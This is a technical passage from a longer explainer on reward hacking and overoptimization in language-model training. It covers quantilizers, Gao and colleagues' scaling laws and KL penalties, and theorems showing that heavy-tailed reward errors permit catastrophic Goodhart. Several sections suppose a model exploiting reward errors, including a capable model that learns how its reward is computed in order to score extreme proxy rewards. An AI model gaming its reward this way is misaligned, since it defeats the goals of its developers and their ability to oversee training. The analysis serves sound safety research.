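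*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which more selection begins to lower true reward. Some problems have no such threshold, because true reward can also rise throughout or fall from the start. Developers can't easily tell these cases apart because they see only the proxy reward, which keeps rising with n in all of them.

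### What the reference distribution has to supply

The cost bound is a multiple of the reference's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is very small. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose that, through distant side effects, half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm, and that the proxy counts neither. Under imitation of π0, the good and harm cancel on average. A quantilizer whose top 0.1% happens to fall in the harmful half does 1,000 units of harm every time, because the bound doesn't guarantee that it keeps any of the good actions that offset the harm under π0.

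Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this matters. If imitation loses at most k on average through things the proxy misses, and the proxy never underrates an action by more than c, then a quantilizer loses at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q. With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.001, this bound is 999, which is already a weak guarantee. If there is no limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action, Carey proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee. The error X can have a heavy right tail, but very large negative errors are a problem because they let rare, uncounted benefits hide the cost of human-like behavior.

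Showing that the expected cost is small may also be impractical. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10⁹ human-like actions is disastrous, developers would need to observe about three billion of them without a disaster. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises unseen until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

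### Behavior too rare to select

A quantilizer can only choose from what the reference distribution already produces. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a human does. Its imitation of a human solver almost never completes a puzzle, so a quantilizer based on that imitation probably won't either. The forum answer about chained actions raises the same problem for curing cancer, where the purpose is to do something people are unlikely to do.

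Developers can reduce q to reach rarer behavior, but this weakens the guarantee. If the reference succeeds at a task with probability s, a quantilizer can succeed half the time only if q is at most 2s. For a disaster that has probability d under the reference, the upper bound on its probability under the quantilizer is then at least d/(2s). If success has a one-in-a-million chance and disaster a one-in-a-billion chance, this is 0.05%. If success instead has a one-in-a-trillion chance, the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no protection. Quantilization is therefore useful when success is much more common than disaster in human-like behavior, which is least likely for the hardest tasks.

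### Human-like actions that start something dangerous

An agent that aims only for a good enough result might get one by building a second agent that maximizes. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the task to a maximizer is very unlikely under π0. But that depends on how people behave, which may change, and programmers already write and run optimizers all the time. If one human-like plan in 100,000 involves launching a dangerously powerful optimizer, and such plans score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could choose them 1% of the time.

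The cost bound still holds here if c counts everything the new system goes on to do, but then the reference's expected cost is no longer tiny. The cap also doesn't carry over to the new system, because, *Embedded Agency* points out, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds.

Several readers have asked why a quantilizer doesn't discard the very top of the ranking, where the strangest actions should be. Choosing only between the 90th and 99th percentiles would help if disasters are concentrated in the top 1%. If nothing is known about where the harm lies, it is slightly worse than choosing from the whole top 10%, because it gives up the highest rewards and raises the cap from 10 to 11. One person replied that someone who knew the distributions of true utility and of a heavy-tailed error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action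 there, but that the answer is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

### Carey's tests

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracts a penalty for doing this.

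For each task, Carey gathered recordings of human play, ranked them by proxy reward, and trained networks to imitate the highest-ranked fraction. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. In all three tasks, the maximizing agents exploited the proxy's flaws. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

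The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than the maximizing agents on every task. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task that satisfied the theorem's conditions.

These results modestly support the theory. An agent that falls over is easy to beat, and imitation alone beat it. The theorem describes an exact quantilizer, whereas the experiments used networks trained on a limited number of recordings. There were 380 pinball games, so the top 1% would be about four. The experiments also didn't include a rare disaster, the case where the cap is supposed to matter most.

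People still disagree about how practical the idea is. One commenter thought that making a quantilizer from a language model "really shouldn't be hard", but expected it to perform too weakly. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer "an open problem". Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the task and on q. For single replies and moderate values of q, repeated sampling is enough. For a long task, finding a plan in the top 0.1% by sampling means carrying out or simulating about a thousand complete plans. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer without that search requires a penalty based on the largest probability ratio rather than the average one.

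## An experiment in which the KL penalty acted like early stopping

The results so far mostly concern exact optima and idealized selection rules. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead trained language models on imperfect rewards and tracked a stand-in for true utility as the models moved away from the reference model. People on both sides of the argument about KL penalties cite this experiment. Its models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the result is now historical, but later researchers have often reused its design.

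### A large reward model in place of human raters

Measuring true utility throughout many training runs would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. Its score, the gold reward, serves as V. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two replies the gold model would score higher. A smaller model's score serves as U.

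They had 100,000 pairs of replies and kept 10% for testing. The policy usually started as a model with 1.2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, which was also the reference model. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They shifted all rewards so that the reference model's average was zero. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

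A riddle in the paper's appendix, about what is full of holes but still holds water, illustrates both overoptimization and a weakness of the design. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. So the gold reward is also only a proxy for human judgment, though a better one.

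### The two curves

Single questions are noisy, but averages over many questions followed simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence D. The average gold reward was close to

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but β here already means the penalty coefficient.)

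Best-of-n gold reward peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), a KL divergence of a²/(4b²) nats, where gold reward is a²/(4b). An appendix graph mislabels this distance, a/(2b), as the maximum gold reward. Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing their values, so the formula doesn't give the peak's exact KL divergence. Whatever the coefficients, though, gold reward returns to the reference model's level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak were at 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147, the whole gain would disappear only at 16 nats, or about n = 24 million.

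For reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The formulas imply the following gold rewards, as a share of each method's maximum.

| KL divergence compared with the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
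| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Eight times | −234% | −11% |

A developer who stops at half or twice the ideal KL divergence therefore loses at most 17% of the possible gain. The bottom rows are less certain because they may extend the curves beyond the range of the experiment. The best-of-n formula did pass one test of extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds at KL divergences very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

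Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but one pass over 8,000 did. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that the safe distance depends mainly on the reward model, though the evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

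The safe distance also depends on the method. Gold reward rose and fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so a figure such as 10 nats means different things for different methods. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

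### What the penalty changed

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues used a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each and added KL penalties of several strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized run but the same gold rewards. A larger penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence on the same gold-reward curve. They concluded that the penalty's effect on gold reward was "akin to early stopping".

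The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, because the tilted policy earns the most proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. But the gold reward did not rise, so all the extra proxy reward from the penalty in this experiment was error. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

Even without the KL penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which also slows its movement away from the reference model. This indirect restraint seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

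In the discussion of leogao's *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the forum post that announced the paper, readers asked how carefully the authors had measured the equivalence. The reply was that they had only seen the gold curves overlap on a graph. They had not measured how far a penalized policy was from an unpenalized one stopped at the same KL divergence. The result was also sensitive to training settings and had not appeared under some others, though it had appeared again in other environments. The authors were less confident in it than in the paper's other findings.

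Another reader noticed that the two procedures must be learning different policies, since their proxy rewards differed, and that the gold model happened to score those policies equally. The reader expected the equivalence to fail for a very good proxy, because a higher proxy reward would then mean a higher gold reward. Penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given divergence, and the guess offered in reply was that the policy may use the extra steps to exploit the proxy further. If so, the effect could disappear once reward models are good enough.

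Lambert writes, without citing an experiment, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps. This contradicts what Gao's team saw, but their result depended heavily on settings, so both may be right about different training runs.

### What each side can take from it

Optimists can point out that gold reward rose before it fell, so moving a moderate distance from the reference model helped. The peak was also broad, and its position was predictable for a given reward model and method. A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, because it holds a run at a chosen distance without anyone having to decide when to stop. Fresh labels also extend the safe range. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points, a and b stay the same, and distances add up, then the reinforcement learning formula gains a term b·d·ln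 k, and the peak occurs at k times the original distance.

Critics can answer that KL divergence did not distinguish good policy changes from bad ones. Two policies at the same distance had the same gold reward but different errors, and the penalty favored the one with the larger error. The penalty also does not indicate where to stop, since the best β depends on where the gold reward peaks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that a tighter KL limit still leaves the policy maximizing a faulty proxy, and recommends correcting the reward instead.

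The critics seem to have the stronger argument about what the penalty does, and the optimists about what distance from the reference model does. The experiment gives neither side much evidence about catastrophes, because it measured average rewards, which could hardly reveal a disaster that occurs once in a million replies. The models were also too weak to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

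The fall in gold reward rules out the simplest case, in which true utility and error are independent and both normal, because gold reward would then never fall. It doesn't show that the errors were heavy-tailed, since light-tailed errors can also produce a fall when they depend on true utility. In the 2022 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. In the version published in 2023, they dropped that discussion and cautioned that a synthetic gold model gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The design also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. According to leogao, that gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

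### Later measurements

The reinforcement learning curve has fit later results fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in D.

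In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, and their proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion. They trained each proxy on 30,000 comparisons that the gold model had labeled. They tried several KL penalties, and gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near the reference model.

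They also tested a method that penalizes the policy for using tokens that the proxy's training data don't support. The proxy predicts which tokens are likely in those data alongside each reward, and training assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token. With this method, gold reward kept improving at KL divergences where the KL-penalized runs had already begun to overoptimize. Differences in the proxy's accuracy help explain why. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two replies was better 75.9% of the time when the replies contained only supported tokens, but only 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The region where the reward is reliable therefore differs from the region close to the reference model in KL. This result is stronger evidence for the critics than the original experiment, because it shows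 that a policy can move further from the reference model and still do better.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing the reward. They repeatedly ran best-of-n against the reward model and lowered the scores of the replies it selected, while keeping the model consistent with the human comparisons. For Reddit posts, this raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty, and it performed well despite ending far from the reference model.

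The most direct challenge to the early-stopping result comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a set of general instructions, they compared training with and without a KL penalty and stopped every run early, according to its win rate during training. If a penalty did nothing except stop a run sooner, the two should have finished about level. The penalized models won more often at all three sizes:

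| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The percentages are win rates against reference answers, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. They don't overturn the 2022 finding, because the experiment compared final models rather than models at equal KL divergence. The penalized runs also had an extra setting to tune. The results may also disagree because of the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of replies, so their training lacked PPO's built-in limit on each step, and an explicit penalty may have mattered more.

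A separate test on summaries measured gold reward against KL divergence for a policy with 1 billion parameters. None of the fixed penalties tested matched runs that periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. In theory, i rounds with penalty β have the same optimum as one round with penalty β/i, so a weaker fixed penalty should have done as well. The gold reward evidently depended on the path that training took, which neither the final KL divergence nor the formula for the optimum takes into account.

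## The proof that a small KL budget permits unlimited proxy reward

Gao and colleagues measured how true utility changed over the range of KL divergence that their training runs covered. Kwa and colleagues asked what a limit on KL divergence guarantees about every policy within it, whether or not training would produce that policy. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward target, however high, and any positive KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has an average proxy reward above the target. Their Theorem 1 proves this for distributions of scores, and their Theorem 3 extends it to language models.

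### Moving a little probability a long way

Let p(t) be the probability that an outcome from the reference model π0 has a proxy reward above t, with rewards shifted so that their average under π0 is zero. The proof uses a constant c and a high threshold t to define a policy whose proxy reward exceeds t with probability c/t. This policy multiplies the probability of every outcome above the threshold by one factor and scales down the probability of every other outcome by another.

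The gain in average reward is easy to bound. The policy has moved a probability of c/t − p(t) from below the threshold to above it. Outcomes above the threshold are worth more than t, and outcomes below it are worth less than zero on average, so the gain is more than

(c/t − p(t)) × t = c − t·p(t).

The reference model's average reward is finite, so t·p(t) shrinks to zero as the threshold t grows. The gain is therefore at least about c, however high the threshold is.

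The KL divergence has only two terms, because the probability ratio is the same for every outcome on a given side of the threshold:

D = (c/t) ln( (c/t)/p(t) ) + (1 − c/t) ln( (1 − c/t)/(1 − p(t)) ).

As t grows, the second term goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach one. The first term is at most (c/t) ln(1/p(t)). A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so for any a > 0, there are arbitrarily high thresholds t where p(t) > exp(−at). At those thresholds, ln(1/p(t)) < at, so the first term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, so can the KL divergence.

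The result depends on whether the reward or its rarity in nats grows faster. An outcome with reward t needs to occur only c/t of the time to raise the average by c, and each occurrence adds about ln(1/p(t)) nats to the KL divergence. The table gives the total KL divergence for c = 10, and the average reward rises by about 10 or more in every row.

| Reward distribution under π0 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
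|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Chance of exceeding t equal to exp(−√t) | 0.26 nats | 0.0099 nats |
| Chance of exceeding t equal to 1/t³ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

For light-tailed distributions, other policies can gain 10 in mean proxy reward with less KL divergence. Exponential tilting requires the least, at 50 nats for the normal distribution and 7.6 nats for the exponential. For the heavy-tailed distributions in the bottom two rows, a policy can achieve the same gain with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

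### The power law in numbers

In the last row, the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The average reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Under the reference model, the reward exceeds 1,000 in about one in a billion outcomes, and those outcomes have an average reward of 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

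When the threshold t is one million, the reference model exceeds it with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The new policy exceeds it once in 100,000 outcomes, and the rewards above the threshold average 1.5 million. Average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is now 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, no policy could raise the average by more than σ√(2D), which for this divergence is 0.024 standard deviations. The gain under the power law is more than 700 times what a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would allow.

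A developer could instead hold the budget at 0.15 nats. At a threshold of a million, the extreme outcomes can then appear 0.43% of the time, which raises the average reward by about 6,500 instead of 15. The average reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

A real language model's rewards are bounded, which limits the gain, but a high bound makes little difference. Suppose developers clip every reward above 1,000 to 1,000. Raising the probability of the clipped outcomes to 1% still increases the expected reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If they clip at 100 instead, the same gain requires raising that probability to 10%, and the divergence is 1.1 nats.

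### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution of single numbers, whereas a language model chooses one token at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models using two features of text generation. Choosing a token always adds that token to the end of the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Kwa and colleagues first apply the construction to whole replies, multiplying the probability of every reply that scores above t by the same factor. Replies with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the original and modified distributions of replies equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. They then derive the next-token probabilities that produce the modified distribution, which always exist because each partial text can arise in only one way. The divergence for a whole reply is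 the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a penalty that averages over tokens instead of summing is even smaller.

In the example with t at 1,000, the construction multiplies the probability of each high-scoring reply by ten million and of every other reply by 0.99. If a first token makes a score above 1,000 ten times likelier than usual, raising the chance to one in 100 million, that token's own probability rises by only 9%. Token probabilities change dramatically only once the earlier tokens have made an extreme score much more likely than it was at the start. The 99% of replies without such scores appear in the same proportions as before, so a person reading a sample of them might notice no change.

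### No penalty is large enough

The same construction directly proves that an objective with a KL penalty has no maximum for any β when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, as the tilting formula already implied. Suppose a proposed best policy has a penalized score M above the reference model's average reward. Setting c to M + 2, then raising t until the gain is more than M + 1 and βD is less than 1, gives a new policy with a higher penalized score.

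With β = 1,000, for example, the policy with a threshold of a million gains 15 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.29. With β at a million, the penalty would be 289, but raising the threshold to a billion reduces it to 0.43 while the gain stays at 15.

When rewards are this extreme, maximizing a KL-penalized objective can favor policies far from the reference model. Suppose that β is 1,000 and a policy produces scores above a million half the time. Its average reward rises by 750,000 and its divergence is 20 nats, so its penalized score rises by 730,000. The low-divergence policy's penalized score rises by less than 15. The guarantees about true utility are strong only when D is small, so they are weaker for the policy that the penalized objective favors.

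### No gain and disaster

Nothing so far has depended on true utility, V. Theorem 2 completes the proof by showing that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, its average stays bounded under any fixed KL budget and returns to the reference model's average as the budget shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this with exponential tilting and a continuity argument, but it also follows from the inequality used earlier to limit the average error. If we set V's average under π0 to zero and the inequality's free parameter to √D, then V's average under π is at most √D + ln(average of exp(√D·V) under π0)/√D. Both terms shrink to zero with D, the second because V averages zero under π0.

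*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the limit of σ√(2D) holds whenever the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For tails between normal and exponential, the limit gains a second term proportional to D. These limits come from the reference model's distribution, so no training algorithm can exceed them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that such arguments fail for heavy tails, because the exponential averages they rely on are then infinite.

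Together, the theorems show that catastrophic Goodhart is possible whenever errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed. In the example with a threshold of a million, if V is normal with standard deviation 1, it can rise by at most 0.024, so almost all of the gain of 15 in proxy reward is error.

Catastrophic Goodhart requires only that true utility V end no higher than the reference model's, which is a weaker condition than V staying about the same. The inequality limits only how far V can rise, so V needs only a light upper tail. Limiting how far V can fall also requires a light lower tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. If both of V's tails are light,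 vanishing divergence leads to the useless case.

Suppose every outcome with a proxy reward above a million has a true utility of −10⁹. Under the reference model, these outcomes have probability 10⁻¹⁸, so they lower average true utility by a billionth, too little to measure. The new policy produces them once in 100,000 outcomes, which lowers average true utility by 10,000. Average proxy reward still rises by 15, and the KL divergence is still 0.0003 nats. If the same outcomes had a true utility of −1, average true utility would fall by only 0.00001.

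The average loss can therefore grow without limit while D goes to zero only if V has a heavy lower tail, where probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. If the lower tail were exponential with a scale of 1, an outcome as bad as −10⁹ would have a probability of about exp(−10⁹), which is far smaller than 10⁻¹⁸.

An outcome may be unacceptable even when utility V is light-tailed. If replies are scored from −1 for a global catastrophe to 1 for an excellent answer, V is bounded and therefore light-tailed. A policy that causes a catastrophe in one reply out of 100,000 barely changes the average on that scale, but at a billion replies a day it would cause 10,000 catastrophes a day. The conclusion that utility ends near the reference model's concerns an average over replies, and it is reassuring only to the extent that V realistically reflects how good or bad each reply is.

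### When light tails let true utility rise

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favorable result. When V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true utility of the optimal policy under a KL penalty grows without bound as β falls to zero (Theorem 4).

The reason is clearest when V and X are independent and both normal. The tilting factor exp(U/β) then equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and each factor shifts only its own variable, so each variable's average rises by its variance divided by β. If V has variance 1, X has variance 9 and β is 0.5, then true utility rises by 2, the error rises by 18, and the KL divergence is 20 nats. True utility accounts for only a tenth of the gain in proxy reward, but it still rises, and halving β doubles the increase.

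The normal shape isn't essential. For any independent V and X with finite averages of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), the error's factor cancels:

average of V under τ = (average of V·exp(V/β) under π0) / (average of exp(V/β) under π0).

The right-hand side does not contain X. As β falls, it puts more weight on the largest values of V, so it grows without limit if V is unbounded above.

As printed, however, Theorem 4 is false in two ways. Its statement omits independence, although the heading above it and the paper's discussion of its assumptions both include it. Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U = −V has a continuous distribution, so every printed condition holds. Tilting toward high U then means tilting toward low V, so average true utility falls by 1/β and goes to minus infinity as β goes to zero.

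The statement can still fail after adding independence, because the definition of a light tail includes the exponential distribution. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let X be exponential with mean 1 and independent of V. At β = 1.01, the optimal policy raises true utility by 0.99 and the error by 100. At β = 1 or below, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists, so the limit as β goes to zero is undefined. The theorem needs the stronger condition that the averages of exp(sV) and exp(sX) are finite for every positive s, which holds for normal and bounded distributions.

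The appendix proof also has a gap. Its final step assumes that the limit of average true utility is infinite, which is what it is meant to prove. The cancellation above correctly proves the favorable result under the stronger condition, which covers a narrower range of cases. Kwa and colleagues reach similar conclusions about heavy and light tails for an agent that picks at random from outcomes above a threshold (Theorems 5 and 6). Those results also rely on independence.

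### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems establish that policies with huge proxy reward and tiny divergence exist, but they don't show that any training process leads to one. Training almost certainly wouldn't produce the most extreme examples, because reinforcement learning changes a policy in response to the outcomes it samples, and an outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ essentially never appears.

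*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes training a tool-using language model for 500 steps with 1,280 attempts at a task per step, or 640,000 attempts in all. If the policy kept sampling as the reference model does, an outcome this rare would appear in about one in 1.6 trillion such runs. One run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 512 replies per step, so collecting 10¹⁸ replies would take about two quadrillion steps. Even the milder example, with a threshold of 1,000 and a probability of one in a billion, would appear in only about one in 1,600 runs of 640,000 samples each.

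For the power law, the highest reward in 640,000 samples from the reference model would typically be around 90. A policy that gains 15 by favoring outcomes at about that level has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats, not 0.0003. Limited sampling therefore rules out most of the large gains at tiny KL divergence that the theorem permits. Heavy tails are still a problem, because a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would allow a gain of only 1.3 at 1.2 nats.

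Such policies may also be hard to find. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound for algorithms that can use a language model only by sampling from it. In the worst case, the number of samples they need to find a near-optimal policy is at least roughly the smaller of exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward, and the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any reply's probability. The bound assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't directly cover a power law. But the policy with a threshold of a million raises some probabilities by a factor of ten trillion, and drawing ten trillion samples would take about 16 million runs of 640,000 samples each.

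Training can fail to reach a better policy even when sampling isn't an obstacle. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that receives exact gradients, which give the best direction for each small update without estimation from samples. They construct a problem in which the starting model already gives the best reply at least a sixth of the time. Training nevertheless drives the probability of that reply almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovering can then take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The example involves good replies with bounded rewards, but it shows that training can fail to reach a better policy in a practical time, even when one exists close to the starting point.

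A policy like the one in Theorem 1 would also be difficult to maintain. With a threshold of a million, its extra reward comes from one reply in 100,000, so a batch of 1,280 replies has a 1.3% chance of containing such a reply. The other batches provide no evidence that the behavior increases reward. Developers who record rewards would have a good chance of noticing the behavior, since about six of 640,000 replies would score above a million when a typical score is below two.

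These points make the exact construction implausible, but training can reach extreme behavior gradually. Nine choices that each have a 1% chance form a sequence with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If each choice raises the reward a little by itself, training can reinforce them one at a time and reach the whole sequence without ever sampling it from the reference model. A more capable model might also work out how its reward is computed and use that knowledge to produce an extreme outcome on its first attempt. The argument from sampling is weakest in these two cases and strongest when high rewards come from isolated accidents.

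In an experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters under a KL penalty. They made the proxy reward artificially heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, although the ranking of replies stays the same. A stronger reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold reward. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Because this collapse came as divergence grew, the runs don't demonstrate the policies in Theorem 1, whose divergence vanishes. They do suggest that heavy tails can also defeat a KL penalty in the more ordinary case where the policy drifts away from the reference model.

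Kwa and colleagues don't expect training with a penalty to usually produce these low-divergence policies, which they describe as one family of high-scoring policies among many. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both go to infinity, which could allow true utility to rise as well. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure, and the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. But a bound can introduce other errors. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards is penalized equally for all losses past the bound, and real financial returns are heavy-tailed.

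They still consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in several settings where designers use KL regularization naively. One is an objective that applies a bounded function to the *average* reward and then penalizes divergence. Once the average is high, further reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so every near-optimal policy must have a divergence close to zero, and the policies in Theorem 1 are exactly the ones that score well. Bounding each *individual* reward would remove the heavy tail.

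They also worry about a hard limit on KL divergence, or a controller that holds it near a target. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Improving quality uses up part of the budget that exploits could use. Suppose the budget is 0.15 nats, exploits score above a million as in the power-law example, and quality is an independent normal variable with standard deviation 1. At the best split, another nat spent on exploits would add about 42,000 units of proxy reward, so the AI would raise quality by only 0.000024 standard deviations. This case is stronger than the one about penalties, because a budget leaves the policy no way to gain by moving further from the reference model. But it still assumes that the AI can find the extreme exploits and increase their severity at will.

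## Whether real reward errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true utility

The theorem that a tiny KL budget permits unlimited proxy reward assumes a heavy-tailed proxy. The theorem that true utility keeps rising assumes a light-tailed error that is independent of true utility. Which theorem applies to a real reward model depends on how quickly large errors become rare compared with large true values, and on whether the size of the errors changes with true utility. Both questions are easier to study in a simpler model of optimization that omits KL divergence.

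### Selecting outcomes above a threshold

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) studied how hard one should optimize a flawed measurement. In their model, an agent picks at random among the outcomes whose proxy reward is at least t, and the designers then raise t. Kwa and colleagues later included the results as their Theorems 5 and 6. Both assume that true utility V and reward error X are independent. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true utility of the selected outcomes returns to the reference model's average as t rises (Theorem 5). If X has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, average true utility grows without limit (Theorem 6).

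The table gives the average true utility of the selected outcomes when V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error X | t = 10 | t = 20 | t = 100 | As t keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5.1 | 10 | 50 | Grows without limit |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Stays at 1 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x equal to 1/x² | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Falls to 0 |

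The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. With two normal variables, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from 5 and 5 than from 10 and 0, so high scores contain substantial amounts of both true utility and error. If both variables instead have a probability density proportional to exp(−√x), a total of 100 is 63 times more likely to come from 100 and 0 than from 50 and 50. One variable then supplies nearly all of a high score, and this is usually the error if the error has the heavier tail.

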